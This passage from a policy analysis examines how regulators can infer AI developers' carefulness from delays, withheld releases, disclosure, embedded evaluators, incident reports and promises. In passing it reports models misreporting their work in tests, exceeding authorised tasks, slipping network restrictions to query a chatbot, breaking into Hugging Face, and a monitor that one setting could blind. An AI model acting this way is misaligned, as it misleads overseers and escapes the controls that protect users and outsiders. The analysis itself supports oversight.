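Quek also ran experiments on how people judge such signals. For sunk, installment and tied-hands costs, a low-cost signal was no more credible than a free one, and credibility jumped only when the cost was high. Reducible costs improved credibility even when they were low. The jump is roughly what the theory predicts, since a one-month delay in the running example achieves much less than a two-month one. But the experiments concerned signals of resolve in international politics, and a regulator that considered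 only the size of the cost could still misjudge a developer. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that companies may count the costs of a signal differently from governments, so a regulator might see a huge sacrifice in a delay that the company's managers considered minor.

CSET's main example of a company sending a costly signal was Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model until another company had released a product of similar ability. CSET took this as a sign that Anthropic wanted to avoid the rush and corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release seemed to have caused, and classed the delay as an installment cost. Amodei later said the choice had lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*.

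The delay may be weaker evidence of Anthropic's intentions than this reading suggests. How much a delay reveals depends on the loss the company expected when it chose to wait, and before ChatGPT few people knew how valuable a consumer chatbot would be. The estimate of the loss also comes from the person with the most to gain from a high figure. And Anthropic stopped waiting after a rival's release, about when further waiting would have become expensive. That timing doesn't distinguish a careful developer facing rising costs from one that had never expected to give up much.

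Some critics suspect that OpenAI heard about Claude and released ChatGPT partly in response, in which case the delay did little to prevent a race. This is speculation, and even if it is right, the delay may still have been sincere. More fundamentally, a regulator could not have inferred anything from the delay until it learned that Anthropic had a model to release.

### The pauses and withheld releases of 2026

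In late September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model did not accurately disclose what it had done in some internal tests, and that it tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

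Cancelling a release weeks before the date is evidence of caution only if a reckless developer would have gone ahead. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* describes a model that had become better at finishing complex tasks but less reliable when explaining how it had done so. A careful developer would probably have cancelled that release, but a company that cared only about sales might well have decided that the product was faulty and cancelled it too, because businesses that want to hand work to an AI agent need to know what it did.

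Liability is another possible reason for the cancellation. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted* reports that Florida's attorney general had been suing OpenAI since June and that a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. If OpenAI had released the model and it had then done damage, the company's own test results would have shown that it knew of the risk. OpenAI was also preparing to list its shares, and a scandal shortly before the sale could have lowered the price. The cancellation may also have cost less than it seems, because OpenAI hopes to build future GPT-6 models on the same base model.

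Suppose that 90% of careful developers and 70% of reckless ones would have shelved a model with these faults. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.3, so a regulator that began with a 0.5 probability that the developer is careful should raise it to 0.56, still below the 0.6 it needs. If the fault had harmed only outsiders and customers would never have noticed it, the figures might have been 80% and 20%, which would have raised the probability to 0.8. GPT-6.1 Astra falls between these cases. Misreporting its work would have harmed customers directly, while its unsafe use of outside tools and services could also have harmed others.

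The official reason for a cancellation is weaker evidence than the cancellation itself. A company that withdraws a product because it works badly has a strong incentive to cite safety instead, particularly when poor performance and safety problems overlap as much as they did here.

OpenAI had also halted some training about a week earlier, after an agent found a gap in its network restrictions and queried a public chatbot. According to Digital Trends, it paused training, evaluation and any running of its most capable systems that involved tool use. OpenAI says the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra was a separate case, so a regulator shouldn't treat the two decisions as a single act of restraint. But they aren't fully independent evidence either, because the same lawsuit and hearing could explain both.

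The pause can be explained without assuming that OpenAI is a careful developer. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and another intrusion would have made its legal position worse and might have frightened off investors ahead of any share listing. The fault could also have made the product worse, because an agent that can ask another chatbot for answers during training may learn to do that instead of the task. Even a company with no concern for outsiders would have needed to find the gap in order to close it.

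The length of the pause could help distinguish these explanations. A company worried only about one gap in its network can restart once it has closed the gap. A reckless company would find it harder to justify waiting longer to make broader changes while rivals catch up. But an open-ended pause is an installment cost that the company can stop paying at any time. Outsiders also cannot easily see whether training has stopped, so a regulator without access to the company's computing records has to rely on the company's statement that it has paused.

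Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview in April looks like stronger evidence, because the model seems to have worked very well. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that Anthropic published a 244-page system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for a model it did not intend to release to the public. Anthropic thought a broad release would be irresponsible because Mythos was so good at finding security flaws. It gave selected technology companies access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could prepare before less responsible developers had similar models.

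A faulty product doesn't explain this case well, but fear of liability does, since criminals might have used a public version to break into almost anything. A company considering a share listing would have had further reason to avoid that liability. Withholding a model because it is too powerful also advertises it. If publicity and sales to selected partners made up for most of the lost revenue, the restriction cost Anthropic little, and a reckless company might have chosen it too. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a sceptical blog post, puts the number of companies with access at around forty and claims that an unauthorised group got in on the day of the announcement. If the group did get in, that is evidence about how well Anthropic secured the model, but it doesn't settle why Anthropic restricted it.

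Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, offer another explanation, treating Project Glasswing as beta testing, a limited release from which the developer learns about risks before a wider one. In their model, which has not yet been peer reviewed, a developer can release a product to everyone at once or to a small group first. The more people test it, the better the chance of learning how harmful it is. The developer expects less harm than the public does and doesn't fully account for harm to outsiders. It may still choose to test first if the risks are uncertain enough and it can withdraw the product later. Users pay less for a product they expect to harm them, so even a selfish developer can benefit from learning how harmful its product is.

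Their theory therefore predicts a restricted release from an ordinary profit-seeking company facing a large unknown risk. This doesn't show that Anthropic was such a company. Helping defenders fix flaws is also a different purpose from learning about the model, though Anthropic could well have had both.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator decide whether a model needs limited testing before wide release, and then use the results to decide whether to allow the release or require the developer to withdraw the model. This policy doesn't depend on guessing the developer's private beliefs. By the earlier argument, if testing were compulsory, a restricted release would no longer be evidence of the developer's intentions. But the regulator would learn more about the model and have less need to know whether the developer was careful.

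### Exceeding the rules to bring rules on rivals

A company may also do more than the law requires because it wants the law to require more. Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, works out when this succeeds. Two firms can use a dirty technology or a clean one that costs more. Both firms know whether the extra cost is small or large, but the government doesn't. One firm has an advantage in using the clean technology. The government would like to make the clean technology compulsory if the extra cost is small, but it suspects the cost is large, so at first it does nothing.

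The firm with the advantage profits from a strict rule even if the clean technology is expensive, because the rule hurts its rival more. Its announcement that compliance is cheap is therefore weak evidence, since it has reason to say so either way. Adopting the clean technology before it has to is more convincing, because the firm loses less by doing so if the technology is cheap. This is another case of single crossing, applied to the cost of compliance instead of the firm's intentions.

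In one of Denicolò's numerical examples, both firms earn 0.111 per period with the dirty technology. If the clean technology is expensive and the stronger firm adopts it alone, its profit falls to 0.063. If the government then makes the technology compulsory, the stronger firm earns 0.141 and its rival only 0.016. Bluffing that the technology is cheap therefore costs the stronger firm 0.049 in the first period and gains it 0.030 in every later period of the same length. This is profitable only if the later stage has more than about 1.65 times the weight of the first. Below that threshold, a firm adopts the clean technology early only if it is cheap, so the government learns whether it is. Above the threshold, some firms bluff, and the government may impose a rule that does more harm than good. Denicolò calls this "over-overcompliance".

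His real example is the oil company Arco. In 1992 California introduced petrol standards that the industry association strongly opposed because they would make refining considerably more expensive. Arco, the largest firm, supported them. Its support is hard to explain if companies exceed the rules only to fend off stricter ones, because such a company would prefer that the stricter rules never came.

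An AI developer that tested much more thoroughly than the law required, and then called for every developer to do the same, might be in Arco's position. Its conduct would be good evidence that it could afford the tests, but much weaker evidence that it was careful, because a reckless company with a cost advantage would gain from the same strategy. It also wouldn't show that rivals could afford the tests. In Denicolò's model, the government already knows how much more the rival would pay, but a real regulator would have to find out.

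Some careful companies may avoid sending signals of this kind. Lyon and Maxwell (2016), in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, consider regulators that can choose how much to demand from each firm. A firm that regulates itself may prevent new legislation, but if the legislation comes anyway, the regulator may demand more from the firm because it has shown that it can do more. In the running example, a careful developer keeps 4 after a two-month delay. If it expected the regulator to respond with new demands costing 5, it would not delay. A regulator that wants to learn from voluntary restraint has to avoid punishing it, and should be slow to conclude that a developer is reckless because it shows no such restraint.

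### When AI lowers the cost of producing evidence

Long and careful documents have traditionally been a costly signal too, because a company that hadn't done the work would have found them hard to write. There is good evidence from hiring that AI can weaken such signals. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), a study of written applications on an online job platform, found that employers valued applications tailored to the job before generative AI but not afterwards. A well-tailored application also stopped predicting whether the worker would complete the job. The paper estimates that without this information employers hire fewer of the most able workers and more of the less able.

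Two theoretical papers from 2026 show that whether a signal still distinguishes strong senders from weak ones depends on how AI changes the difference in their costs. In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026), AI saves weaker applicants more effort than stronger ones. At some levels of quality, improving an application can take a weak applicant with AI less effort than a strong applicant without it. A strong applicant would then have to produce something far better to stand out, and if the recognition isn't worth that, both submit applications of the same quality. This happens only at some prices for AI assistance. When several providers compete to sell the same technology at cost, strong and weak applicants again submit applications of different quality.

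Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, also find that buying AI output does not always hide a worker's type. Weaker workers buy some of the output they submit, so stronger workers have to produce more to stay ahead, and employers can still tell them apart. When AI is abundant and workers can also sell their output elsewhere, what they submit no longer depends on how hard they work.

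Both papers are about workers, so applying them to safety reports is an inference. Suppose each page of a convincing report costs a careful developer 0.02 and a reckless one 0.06, because the reckless one has to invent or hastily assemble material the careful one already has. A 100-page report lets the regulator tell them apart, at a cost of 2 to the careful developer. If AI cuts the costs per page to 0.01 and 0.015, the regulator needs a 400-page report to tell them apart, which costs the careful developer 4. The regulator learns no more and has four times as much to read. If AI cuts both costs to 0.01, the regulator can't tell them apart by a report of any length.

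How far this applies depends on what makes a good report hard to produce. AI can make the writing easier without making the experiments easier, and a regulator that checks the experiments may still learn a lot. Vaccari's model includes evidence that AI cannot easily imitate, such as a supervised work trial, and enough of this evidence always restores full separation. For a developer, the nearest equivalent would be a test supervised by the regulator's own staff. But smaller increases in supervision sometimes leave the employer in the model knowing less, because they lead the AI provider to change its product and prices to serve weaker applicants instead of stronger ones.

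## Disclosure, silence and tests that were never run

A developer can use AI to pad a safety report, but it can't easily fake a test result that someone else could reproduce, so it can only choose whether to disclose the result. Evidence about capabilities is therefore close to verifiable disclosure and far from cheap talk. Tests can understate a model's real capabilities, so the regulator should treat even an honest result as a minimum. The regulator also has to decide what to infer about a developer that discloses nothing.

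### Why silence can give everything away

Suppose danger is measured on the scale from the discussion of cheap talk, which runs from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely. Suppose also that every developer has tested its model, that the regulator knows this, and that each developer wants the mildest response it can get.

1. If nobody disclosed, the regulator would respond to everyone with the average, 0.5. A developer with a danger of 0.2 would rather disclose and get 0.2, and so would every other developer below 0.5.
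2. Only developers above 0.5 are now silent. Their average is 0.75, so the regulator responds to silence with 0.75, and developers between 0.5 and 0.75 do better by disclosing.
3. The average danger of the silent developers rises to 0.875, which drives out the next group, and so on.
4. In the end every developer discloses, except perhaps one with a danger of exactly 1, which gets the same response either way.

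*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) credits this result, known as unravelling, to papers that Grossman and Milgrom each published in 1981. Unravelling requires no disclosure law, only a regulator who is suspicious of silence. The safest developers start the process because they have the most to gain from showing their results.

Unravelling stops early if disclosure harms the developer. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the possible harms. Figures on how much computing power a company gives its internal models might reveal its research strategy, and an admission that models work with little human supervision might attract regulators' attention. Suppose disclosing is as bad for a developer as a response 0.1 stricter. The developer at the cut-off, *x*, is then indifferent between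 disclosing and staying silent when *x* + 0.1 = (1 + *x*)/2, which gives *x* = 0.8. The most dangerous fifth stay silent, and the regulator responds to them with 0.9, which is still fairly accurate.

Silence is harder for the regulator to interpret if the cost of disclosure varies and only the developer knows it. A silent developer might have a safe model and a valuable secret, or it might be hiding good results for fear of stricter rules. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) treats this as the general case. It combines every reason for withholding evidence into one private, random cost or benefit and derives the conditions under which unravelling still occurs.

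Developers can also exaggerate these costs. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that developers can shield conduct that harms the public by claiming that disclosure would reveal trade secrets or help people game a system. Disclosure is how the public finds out about such conduct, so it may be worth requiring even when the claims have merit. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues suggest publishing summaries and giving sensitive details confidentially to regulators or trusted third parties. If that cut the cost from 0.1 to 0.02, only the most dangerous 4% would stay silent.

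### When results may not exist

Although a developer can prove what a test found, it can hardly prove that it never ran one. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, wanted to explain why managers withhold earnings forecasts that would move the share price without helping competitors. In his model, a manager may have no information, so one with bad news can pretend to have none.

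Let *q* be the probability that a developer has test results, and let *x* be the highest danger that any developer discloses.

1. A share 1 − *q* of developers have no results. Their average danger is 0.5.
2. A share *q*(1 − *x*) have results above *x* and hide them. Their average danger is (1 + *x*)/2.
3. The regulator can't distinguish these groups, so it responds to silence with their combined average, (1 − *qx*²) / (2(1 − *qx*)).
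4. A developer with a danger of exactly *x* must be indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so this average must equal *x*. Rearranging gives (*q*/2)*x*² − *x* + 1/2 = 0.

| Chance that results exist (*q*) | Highest danger disclosed (*x*) | Share of all developers that are silent | Share of silent developers that are hiding results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% | none |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 10% | 90% |
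| 0.8 | 0.69 | 45% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 71% | 29% |

If the regulator has even a one per cent doubt that results exist, developers of the most dangerous 9% of tested models can keep their results hidden. The doubt also hurts developers that have no results. At *q* = 0.8 the regulator responds to every silent developer with 0.69, although the average danger is 0.5 for those without results and 0.85 for those hiding them. The regulator's expected loss, again the squared gap between danger and response, is 0.032, compared with 0.017 if every developer with results had to show them.

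How much concealment matters depends on what the regulator does when a developer stays silent. In the running example, oversight costs 4. If a model left alone does harm equal to 10 times its danger, the regulator wants to oversee any model with a danger above 0.4. The average danger among silent developers' models is at least 0.5, so the regulator oversees them all. Developers with models below 0.4 disclose their results to avoid oversight, and the rest gain nothing by hiding theirs, because they would be overseen either way. Hiding results benefits a developer only if the regulator treats it more leniently than it would if it knew the results, as happens when a regulator has to prove danger before it can act.

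In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI said it reports outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant". If a reader finds nothing about a particular danger, they can't tell whether the testers didn't look for it, found nothing, or found something OpenAI considered irrelevant. The same problem arises when a developer runs many tests and shows only some. A regulator that sees eight passes can infer that two other tests went badly if it knows the developer ran ten, but otherwise the results look like a perfect record.

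One remedy is for developers to register tests before running them. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) cites a result by Gentzkow and Kamenica that disclosure requirements never change the outcome when the audience can see the sender gathering evidence and each type of sender can fully prove what it is. The regulator would then mainly need to know which tests took place, because its suspicion of withheld results would lead developers to disclose them.

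Regulators could also penalise developers for hiding results, but theorists disagree about the effect of such penalties. According to *Damages and Materiality* (2024), Dye found in 2017 that higher damages for non-disclosure led to less disclosure when someone was selling an asset. The usual explanation is that damages act as insurance, so a buyer who can claim them later worries less about the seller's silence now. The 2024 paper's own model predicts that higher damages can make a firm switch to full candour sooner. The insurance effect is probably weaker for AI regulators, because a later fine does little to compensate them for a serious accident.

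The paper also describes a model by Schantl and Wagenhofer in which firms disclose good news and hide moderately bad news, but disclose very bad news because hiding it would damage their reputation too much. If AI developers behaved like that, silence would suggest moderate danger.

### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

In practice a developer decides whether to test, though this section has so far treated having results as a matter of chance. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that, paradoxically, a seller will test its product and disclose the result if disclosure is voluntary, but may not if it is mandatory.

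For example, suppose a developer doesn't know where its model falls on the danger scale until it tests it. If disclosure is voluntary and the regulator expects nobody to test, silence gets a response of 0.5. A developer that tests in secret has an even chance of finding a danger below 0.5, which it discloses, for an average response of 0.25. Otherwise it says nothing and gets 0.5. Its average response is 0.375, so the test is worth 0.125 to it. If the regulator expects everybody to test, silence gets a response of 1, and the test is worth 0.5.

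Now suppose the law requires developers to disclose any results they have, and they comply. Silence then shows that a developer has no results, and a silent developer gets 0.5. A developer that tests also gets 0.5 on average, because it has to disclose bad results as well as good ones. If the test costs anything, the developer is better off not testing. Fear of lawsuits over known risks gives it another reason not to test.

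A developer that already suspects its model is safe expects a good result, so it wants to test even if it must disclose the result. This makes developers that don't test look worse. The incentive to test also depends on how the regulator treats untested models. In the running example, the regulator oversees an untested model, while a test gives the developer a 40% chance of a result below 0.4 and freedom from oversight, which is worth 6. The developer would therefore pay up to 2.4 to test even under mandatory disclosure. If oversight cost the regulator 6 instead of 4, it would not oversee untested models, and testing would only give the developer a 40% chance of losing that freedom. A disclosure law therefore discourages testing most where regulators are lenient towards untested models.

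A developer with a duty to test can no longer claim ignorance, so *q* is 1 and disclosure unravels even when it is voluntary. But the developer may still choose how thoroughly to test, and the half-hearted test from the first example would satisfy a badly written duty. *Test Design* finds that when sellers choose the test, simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market, and that a planner could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass.

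Cheaper testing may not help much. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) studies a sender that chooses how precise its evidence will be, where more precision costs more. Even as the cost approaches zero, the sender chooses an especially inefficient kind of evidence. The paper contrasts this with an earlier model in which nearly everybody takes the test once it becomes cheap. One difference is that the sender in the earlier model picks from a set menu of tests instead of designing its own evidence, which is a reason for a regulator to specify the tests itself.

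### Terms that only safe developers would accept

A regulator can also learn from the terms that developers accept. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, a developer pays an entry fee and picks a licence that lets it earn up to a capped amount, depending on how its model performs on test data. The regulator wants every compliant developer, and no non-compliant one, to expect to earn more than the fee. Non-compliant developers then choose to stay out, and the regulator doesn't have to prove anything against them.

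Suppose the fee (*C*) is 2 and passing a test earns freedom from oversight, worth 6 (*R*). The regulator uses the thorough test from the first example, which catches 70% of dangerous models and never fails a harmless one. A developer with a harmless model gains 4 after paying the fee. One with a dangerous model has a 30% chance of passing, worth 1.8, so it would lose 0.2 on average by applying. To deter such developers, a dangerous model's chance of passing can't exceed *C*/*R*, which is one third here. If the test caught only 20% of dangerous models, the fee would have to be at least 4.8, and a developer with a harmless model would gain at most 1.2.

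This works only while the developer is unsure whether its model will pass. If a developer with a dangerous model could run the regulator's exact test in private, it would apply whenever the model happened to pass, so the regulator would need fresh or secret questions. A developer that wrongly believed its model was harmless would also apply.

The paper proves that a scheme of this kind can exclude all and only the non-compliant developers if and only if the non-compliant test results form a closed, convex set. Convexity means that any random mixture of two models that break the rule must also break it.

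Many sensible rules don't meet this condition. Suppose a rule limits a model's harmful help to fewer than 5% of requests about cyberattacks and fewer than 5% of requests about biological weapons. Model A gives harmful help with 8% of the cyberattack requests and none of the biological weapons requests, and model B does the reverse, so both break the rule. But a developer that sends each request to A or B with equal probability gives harmful help with 4% of each kind and complies, although neither model has improved.

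The regulator can't solve this by designing a better licence. The mixture's average profit from any licence is halfway between A's and B's, so a licence that is profitable for the mixture must also be profitable for A alone or B alone.

The problem comes from having two requirements at once, since a limit on either rate alone would meet the condition. Rules about a model's worst result, such as its accuracy for the group it serves worst, have the same problem. A regulator could ban the mixtures too, but in this example it could then license only models whose two rates add up to less than 5%, so it would reject an honest developer whose single model had a rate of 4% on each. It could instead limit a weighted average of the two rates, but a good cyberattack score could then make up for a bad biological one.

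The paper's experiments are small. In one simulation, a provider mixed three forbidden patterns of results. A regulator that tested against each pattern separately gave it a licence, while a regulator that also tested against mixtures did not. In another, two models had to classify pictures of waterbirds and landbirds, and the non-compliant one relied too much on the background. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, the compliant model reached the cap and the other never earned back its fee. Bird pictures are plentiful and mistakes on them are common enough to count, but the failures that worry AI regulators most may be too rare to show up in any affordable test.

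### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a company with roughly an employee's access, so it may learn of a result that the developer would rather not mention. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried this at Anthropic in March 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents. The researcher found that changing a single setting could hide an agent's activity from the monitor. An outsider would probably have missed this. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to ongoing embedded evaluation, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised evaluators employee-like access.

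How much a regulator can learn from such evaluators depends on who controls their reports. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter. Developers could remove sensitive information but not findings that merely look bad, and evaluators would state whether the cuts affected their conclusions. The paper also considers an exit clause, which would let a developer stop publication as long as the public was told that the assessment had taken place. It warns that disclosing only that a review took place could create a false sense of security.

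By the logic of unravelling, once everyone knows that a review has produced findings, a developer that blocks their publication can't pretend to have none. The blocked report should then count against the developer, as the missing safety plan did earlier. If the review itself is secret, regulators can infer almost nothing from the lack of a published report.

The power to edit a report can do more damage than the power to block it. Suppose that an honest report would be favourable for 80% of careful developers and 40% of reckless ones. A favourable report then has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the regulator's belief that the developer is careful from 0.5 to 0.67. This holds even if developers can block bad reports, because blocking doesn't make any more reports favourable. But if developers could make half of the bad reports look good by cutting parts of them, 90% of careful developers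 and 70% of reckless ones would have a favourable report. The regulator's belief would then rise only to 0.56, too low for it to leave the developer alone.

Terms for outside evaluators vary a lot. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, it saw the unredacted text and judged the redactions against four criteria. This kind of independent check gives readers more reason to trust a redacted report.

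UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has since given up any right to block METR's publications. It can ask for cuts only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified. A long silence from METR would therefore be hard to attribute to a veto. It might mean that METR had found little or hadn't finished, and a fixed publication date would help rule out the latter. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access still need its permission to publish, so their silence could also mean that Anthropic refused.

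OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Apollo Research, one of the four, can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo is allowed to announce that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and regulators could learn from a string of such announcements. Transluce, another evaluator, can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so regulators could infer nothing from its silence on those models.

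Timing and money also affect what evaluators find. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer that chooses when reviews happen may invite evaluators when it expects good news. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic named Accenture, a consultancy it already runs a joint business group with, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

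Some theory supports that worry. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2022) finds that a profit-maximising certifier creates the conditions in Dye's model, where some sellers get information, the rest stay uninformed, and the market learns only part of the truth. Evaluators that depend on developers for income might likewise profit by leaving them a plausible excuse for silence. Nonprofit evaluators with their own funding have less reason to do so, though they still depend on developers for access.

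### Incident reports

What an incident reveals about a developer depends on who reports it. Suppose 20% of careful developers and 50% of reckless ones have a serious incident in a given year. Suppose also that careful developers notice and report 90% of their incidents, while reckless ones report only 20% because they monitor less and hide more.

| What the regulator sees | Careful developers | Reckless developers | Belief that the developer is careful |
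|---|---|---|---|
| The developer reports an incident | 18% | 10% | 0.64 |
| The developer reports nothing | 82% | 90% | 0.48 |

On these assumptions, a developer that reports its own incident is more likely to be careful than one that reports nothing. If outsiders were equally likely to discover any incident, whichever developer caused it, the probability that the developer is careful would fall to 0.29 after they discovered one. A regulator that treated self-reported incidents the same as those found by outsiders would punish careful developers for reporting and would soon receive fewer reports.

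Silence about incidents may also mean that nobody has noticed them. Charnock and colleagues note that cyber incidents during Anthropic's own testing initially went undetected. Even an honest company would have had nothing to report until it found them, and a legal duty to report, like the one in SB 53, can't make a company report incidents it hasn't detected. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of a test. More outside partners would make a clean record more convincing, provided they could report to the regulator themselves.

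### Whistleblowers

Employees know about tests that the company never ran and results that it never published, but a regulator can infer little from their silence if they are afraid to speak. Suppose that in a given year someone at 5% of careful developers would make a serious complaint to the regulator, perhaps over a misunderstanding. At reckless developers, the figure is 50% if the law protects staff well, but only 10% if staff are afraid. With good protection, a year without complaints raises the regulator's probability that a developer is careful from 0.5 to 0.66, which is enough for the regulator to leave the developer alone. If staff are afraid, the probability rises only to 0.51.

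A reckless developer has a reason to frighten its staff, so a regulator has to look at how a company treats people who talk to outsiders. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report carried by Formosa Deportiva. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and feared searches of their personal phones. OpenAI disputed that characterisation and said it remained committed to outside assessment.

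A regulator can't settle that dispute from public statements, and a company may have good reasons to enforce confidentiality. But even a justified dismissal can scare other staff if they don't know what they're allowed to disclose. The regulator should then infer less from their silence, whichever side is right. Legal protection works best if employees know in advance what they may reveal and to whom, and Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded evaluators' contracts should also preserve whistleblowing rights. Frightened employees are also likely to be guarded with embedded evaluators, so a regulator that hears no complaints and then reads a favourable evaluation shouldn't treat the two as independent evidence.

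## Promises without penalties

Evaluators and whistleblowers can report only what a developer has already done, whereas a promise concerns what it will do. An unenforced commitment is a public promise, such as a pledge to test every new model for a month before release, that carries no formal penalty if broken. Making one requires no immediate sacrifice, so careful and reckless developers have equal reason to do it, and the regulator learns nothing from hearing the pledge. It can learn something later by seeing whether the developer keeps the promise once doing so becomes a burden.

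### A promise to wait one month

Suppose every developer promises to hold back its next model for a month of safety testing. As in the earlier example of delays, the month lowers a careful developer's payoff by 1 and a reckless one's by 3, and freedom from oversight raises either's payoff by 6.

A one-month wait is too short to separate the types. It lowers a reckless developer's payoff by 3, as much as the cheaper safety review did, so the semi-separating equilibrium is the same as with that review. Every careful developer keeps the promise, and so do two thirds of reckless ones. The regulator therefore assigns a probability of 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6 to a promise-keeper being careful, and leaves half of the promise-keepers alone. On average, a careful developer gains 6 × 1/2 − 1 = 2 by keeping its promise, and a reckless one gains nothing.

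Developers keep five out of six promises here, but 40% of those that keep their word are reckless. Although any developer that breaks a promise is certainly reckless, the regulator's average loss is still 4.

A regulator can be certain that a developer that breaks its promise is reckless only if careful developers always keep theirs. If emergencies forced 5% of careful developers to break their promises, the equilibrium share of reckless developers that kept theirs would fall slightly, to 63%, and a developer that broke its promise would have a 12% chance of being careful.

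The promise itself does not affect this calculation, since developers that waited a month without announcing it would face the same payoffs. In practice a promise helps because the regulator then knows in advance what to look for. Without one, a developer that released a model immediately could say that it had never seen any need to wait. A promise of "adequate testing" is much less useful, since the developer can decide afterwards what was adequate.

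### Why companies keep promises that nobody enforces

In the example, developers keep their promises because they hope for lenient treatment. Economists have found other reasons in environmental policy, where governments have long relied on voluntary agreements with polluters.

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, model a regulator and a polluter that bargain while a legislature may impose a mandatory standard. The polluter accepts an agreement only if it costs no more than the expected cost of the law, which is the cost of complying with the law multiplied by the probability that it would otherwise pass. The polluter is therefore willing to accept a more demanding agreement when the law is more likely to pass, but how much it actually concedes depends on which side has more bargaining power.

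For AI developers, the threat that secures the most compliance may reveal the least about which developers are careful. Suppose a legislature, rather than the regulator, decides on oversight, and a developer that breaks its promise raises the probability of a law that would leave it worse off by 6. A careful developer gains 1 by breaking its promise, so it keeps the promise if a breach would raise that probability by more than 1/6. A reckless developer gains 3, so it keeps the promise only if the increase would be more than 1/2. If the increase is 1/3, only careful developers keep their promises. If it is 2/3, both types do, and observers can't tell them apart.

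The threat of a law also weakens when several companies share it. If one company's breach raises the probability of a law by only a tenth, the company expects to lose 0.6, which is less than even a careful developer saves by breaking its promise. Each company would then prefer to break its own promise while its rivals keep theirs.

*Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements* (Glachant, 2007) considers agreements that no court can enforce. A polluter can sign one to hold off legislation and then ignore it, so the threat of legislation has to remain after the signing. For the threat to deter a breach, somebody must notice the breach, and the law must follow soon enough to matter. Suppose a breach would certainly lead to a law costing the developer 6, but only after two years, and developers give a cost two years away 40% of the weight of an immediate one. The threat is then worth 2.4, enough to make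 a careful developer keep its promise but not a reckless one. This assumes that developers believe the threat, which they may not.

Companies may also keep promises so that nobody campaigns for a law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, assume that citizens who want stricter rules must first pay to organise and lobby. Suppose a law would be worth 5 to them and campaigning would cost 2. If companies voluntarily make improvements worth 3, the law would add only 2, so campaigning would no longer be worth the cost. This works only if organising is costly for citizens. The improvements must also be hard to reverse, or companies could undo them once the campaign had dissolved.

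Maxwell and colleagues also found that toxic emissions fell more in American states with more members of conservation groups, which they used as a measure of the threat of regulation. That fits the theory, though companies in those states may also have had customers who cared more about the environment. If a company behaves well to pre-empt regulation, its behaviour shows that it fears regulation, and a reckless company has at least as much reason to fear regulation as a careful one.

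Penalties can come from somewhere other than the law. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, model a race between developers that can work safely or cut corners. Safe work is slower and more expensive, but a developer that cuts corners may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains. If cutting corners makes development 1.5 times as fast, the results depend on the probability of that disaster:

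- Below one third, the developers as a group do better if everyone takes the risk.
- Between one third and about 0.78, they would all be better off working safely, but competition leads them to cut corners.
- Above 0.78, they work safely without any intervention.

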